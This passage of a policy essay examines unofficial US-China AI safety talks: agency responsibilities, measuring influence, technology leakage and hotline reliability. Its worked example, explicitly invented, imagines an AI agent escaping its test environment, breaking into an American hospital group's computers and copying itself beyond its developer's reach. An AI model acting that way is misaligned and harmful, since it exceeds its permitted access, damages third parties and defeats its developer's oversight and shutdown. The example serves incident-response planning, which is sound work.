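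US restrictions make some invitations difficult. BAAI is on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that limits exports of American goods and technology. The list does not cover conversation about published research, but universities and companies may still prefer to stay away. The Asia Society expects BAAI's participation in official talks to be "awkward". Organisers who want to hear about BAAI's work could limit the session to published papers or invite another laboratory that works on the same problem.

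Access to American models is even more sensitive. Anthropic included no Chinese institution in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their systems. Anthropic's chief executive also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system properly without using it, but in Washington such requests easily look like attempts to obtain American technology. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep model access off the official agenda, along with chip exports and any pressure on China to restrict open-source models. Track II participants can still discuss how to make open models safer, a technical problem neither country has solved.

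### Which topics belong with whom?

University experts are best at defining problems and working out options. They are worse at anything that depends on secret information or on one agency's willingness to change its routine. The following division is a rough guide based on who controls what in China:

| Topic | What unofficial experts can do | Who has to act in China |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and risk tiers | Most of the work | TC260, under the CAC |
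| Tests for loss of control | Compare published methods, with laboratory staff present | The CAC and MIIT |
| Reporting AI incidents | Draft a procedure and try it out | The CAC at home, the foreign ministry abroad |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Write scenarios | The police and state security ministries |
| Military cyber operations | Suggest limits | The military |
| Nuclear command | Suggest principles and definitions | Top leaders and the military |

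The first three rows contain the easiest topics. Sun recommends concentrating on less sensitive, non-military subjects for now and limiting military discussions to deepening principles the two countries already share. ChinaTalk similarly suggests starting with a working group to share information that each side loses little by disclosing, focused on threats that experts can discuss technically and on which the two governments' interests align. MacCarthy and Schonander's short list covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure.

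It is harder to know which ministry to approach about loss of control, because none is clearly responsible for it. Organisers could present it to the CAC as a testing and incident response problem, and to MIIT as a product defect. If they gave a general warning about extinction instead, both would probably listen politely but not follow up.

Talks on military topics need at least former officers, and eventually serving ones. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles, whereas Washington has no single office for AI. That department is therefore the obvious first reader in Beijing for a paper on nuclear command. But it can't speak for the armed forces, so organisers shouldn't take its interest as the military's consent.

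### How can organisers tell that a message arrived?

Much Chinese policy advice is given in secret memos, so foreign participants may never learn whether their paper reached a leader. They can still improve their chances of finding out.

Organisers can simply ask the Chinese participants which office will receive the summary, and what they would need to change for that office to read it. A specific answer, such as "the CAC's emergency response centre", is better than "the relevant departments", which leaves no particular person responsible for replying. At the next round, organisers can ask what the office thought. A detailed objection is more encouraging than praise because it shows that somebody read the summary.

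If the two teams invent an unusual term or a particular threshold and it later appears in a TC260 draft, that is also decent evidence that the paper reached the drafters. A statement by Xi that AI should remain under human control would not be evidence of influence, because he has said so since 2023. Publishing a dated version of the paper lets readers check that its wording came first.

The China-U.S. Green Fund and an American organisation, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, use such a method in a separate dialogue they host on the digital economy. After four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing in October 2025, the participants published recommendations and a list of delegation members in the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). This lets participants speak freely while allowing anyone to check later what happened to the recommendations.

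The strongest sign that the talks had influence would be a change in what an agency does. For example, TC260's emergency guide has no category for loss of control. If experts from both countries recommended adding one and the next edition did so in similar words, the recommendation would probably be part of the reason.

### From a seminar paper to an official channel

The September agreement left most practical questions open. In mid-November, public statements still didn't say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Experts in unofficial talks could fill in these details.

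In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren proposed a permanent forum based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They concluded from earlier dialogues that such arrangements can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The forum would develop shared definitions, exchange information, set up notification procedures and review incidents. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would work in subgroups.

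Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment and gets into the computers of an American hospital group. The hospitals see an attack from China. The company knows that it was an accident but has lost track of some copies of the agent. A procedure for this case could develop as follows (the details are invented):

1. A researcher at Tsinghua and one at Brookings write a ten-page paper. They propose that a government send a warning when an AI system acts without its developer's permission, reaches computers in the other country, and is still running an hour after the developer tried to stop it.
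2. They attach a form. It asks for the time, the type of system, the likely targets, technical signs by which defenders can recognise it, and a telephone number. The sender also ticks "accidental", "unauthorised" or "under investigation", the three possibilities that Jiang wants a hotline to convey. The form doesn't ask how the company built the agent.
3. The dialogue tries out the form in an exercise, with people from Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and American testing groups. They find that an hour is too long for a system that copies itself quickly, and cut it to 15 minutes.
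4. The Chinese author sends a short internal report through the university, naming the CAC and the foreign ministry as the bodies that should act. A colleague in TC260's working group raises the same idea there. The American author briefs the Treasury, CAISI and the government's cyber agencies.
5. The agencies object. The CAC's emergency centre wants the form to use the four severity levels in TC260's guide. Security officials on both sides don't want to name the company. The military wants its own line. The authors accept the first two requests and leave military systems to existing defence channels, as Godek and Elmgren recommend.
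6. Officials discuss the revised form privately at a Track 1.5 meeting, then adopt it in the government dialogue. Each side names an office that is open day and night and authorises its duty officer to send the first warning without asking a minister.
7. The two offices hold a drill every few months. After a real incident, they meet to review what went wrong.

The authors would have the most control in the first three steps. After that they would depend on officials, and the sixth step could fail if neither government wants to give a duty officer that much authority. But even a form that officials reject would show which questions they can't yet agree on.

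In this case the leaders have agreed to a channel but no procedure for it is public yet, so the experts need to offer something officials can use at the next meeting rather than argue for creating a channel. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official AI talks. Another long pause could follow if nobody knows how to use the new channel.

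### Do the talks leak technology?

IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* distinguishes two risks of unofficial talks. A participant might spread knowledge about how to build more dangerous AI systems, or might reveal how capable a country's or company's systems already are. Discussing definitions and published test methods carries little risk of either. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its test environment is more dangerous, since it could help someone build an agent that escapes on purpose.

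An incident warning also reveals to the other government that a company's model can break into foreign computers. But the victims would probably discover the break-in anyway, and without a warning they would be more likely to treat it as a deliberate attack.

Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an Asia Society event that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chu argued that avoiding talks has a downside too, which is a fair reply to people who consider only what China might learn. But Chu also mentioned exploiting those vulnerabilities, which a Chinese security official would fear. Organisers can reduce this problem by agreeing on topics in advance and keeping unreleased models out of the discussion.

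### Do they give governments an excuse to do nothing?

American critics make two opposite complaints about dialogue. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking but warns that the talks could gradually lead to enforceable limits on American companies, as talks about warships and biological weapons once led to treaties. People who worry about frontier risk may fear that friendly meetings let governments appear responsible while companies carry on as before.

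The record so far supports the second complaint more than the first. After 14 rounds and several statements by scientists, the talks have produced no known limit on what any developer in either country may build. In September, China rejected a slowdown, which also shows that experts can't deliver an agreement its leaders don't want. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, acknowledged the work of Track II participants but wrote in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that there was "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement".

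It is less clear that the dialogues weakened governments' own efforts. Official talks lapsed after 2024 largely because the US administration changed, and they probably would not have resumed sooner if the experts had stopped meeting. The risk that dialogue becomes an excuse for inaction is greater now that official talks exist, because both governments can point to a process. Experts can guard against this by setting a deadline for each proposal and saying publicly when officials have missed it. Chinese participants would find this harder than Americans, since they can't easily embarrass their own government.

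### Would a hotline work in a crisis?

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has good reasons to doubt that Chinese officials would respond quickly to American calls in a crisis. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, they refused to answer calls from their American counterparts. Freeman argues that junior Chinese officers can't act on their own initiative, and that nobody wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. That could be too slow for an exchange of automated cyberattacks, which could be over in minutes.

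The procedure above avoids part of this problem. In the hospital case, the Chinese side would send the first message, and it would have a strong interest in explaining the accident before Washington retaliated. The duty officer would only have to say that an incident had happened, without taking a political position on it. But the officer might still be afraid to report an embarrassing failure by a famous Chinese company, and written permission to send a warning won't remove that fear if officers expect to be punished for using it.

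A hotline is therefore least reliable in the fastest crises, where rules that work without a call matter more. Sisson proposes one such rule, that both countries let only humans start AI-enabled attacks on vital infrastructure. If both followed it, a false alarm would alert an officer instead of setting off an automatic counterattack. Neither government could easily check that the other was following the rule, though each would have its own reasons to follow it.

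The incident channel is easier to test. Each side could call the other at unannounced times and record how long the other took to answer. A few months of such calls would show whether Freeman's objection applies to the new channel too.
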